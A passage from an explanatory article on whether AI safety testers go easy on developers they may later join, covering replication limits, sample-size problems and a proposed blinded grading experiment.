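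Replication has limits, however, because a tester can often explain a difference by saying she had an earlier version of the model or used different prompts. Eric Syphard, Booz Allen's head of AI, told Curi that many evaluations don't measure how much a model's answers vary with the prompt. Without that measurement, nobody can tell whether a mild result came from a favourable choice of prompts or from chance. Outsiders also can't repeat an assessment that relies on a developer's internal documents, as METR's work on AI research at Anthropic did.

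Leniency is therefore most likely where a tester interprets confidential evidence about a company she would like to join. Embedded evaluators do a lot of this interpretation. The risk is much smaller for a public benchmark with a fixed scoring method, and a cooling-off period there would bring little benefit relative to its drawbacks.

### Why AI's own records can't settle this yet

AI testing produces too few evaluations for a study like the one on patents. Suppose testers were as biased towards future employers as patent examiners were, and each evaluation ended in a pass or fail. By the usual statistical standards, a researcher would need around 500 evaluations by people who later joined the developer, and another 500 by people who didn't, to detect the bias reliably. CAISI had completed just over 40 evaluations of all kinds by May 2026.

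An experiment would be quicker. A testing body could take old transcripts from public models, remove the developers' names from half of them, and ask its staff to grade how dangerous each answer is. If people who used to work for a developer, or would like to, graded its models more gently only when they could see the name, that would be good evidence of bias. Each person could grade hundreds of transcripts, so even a small staff would produce useful data. The experiment would probably understate the problem, because graders who knew its purpose might be unusually careful and some would recognise a model from its style.
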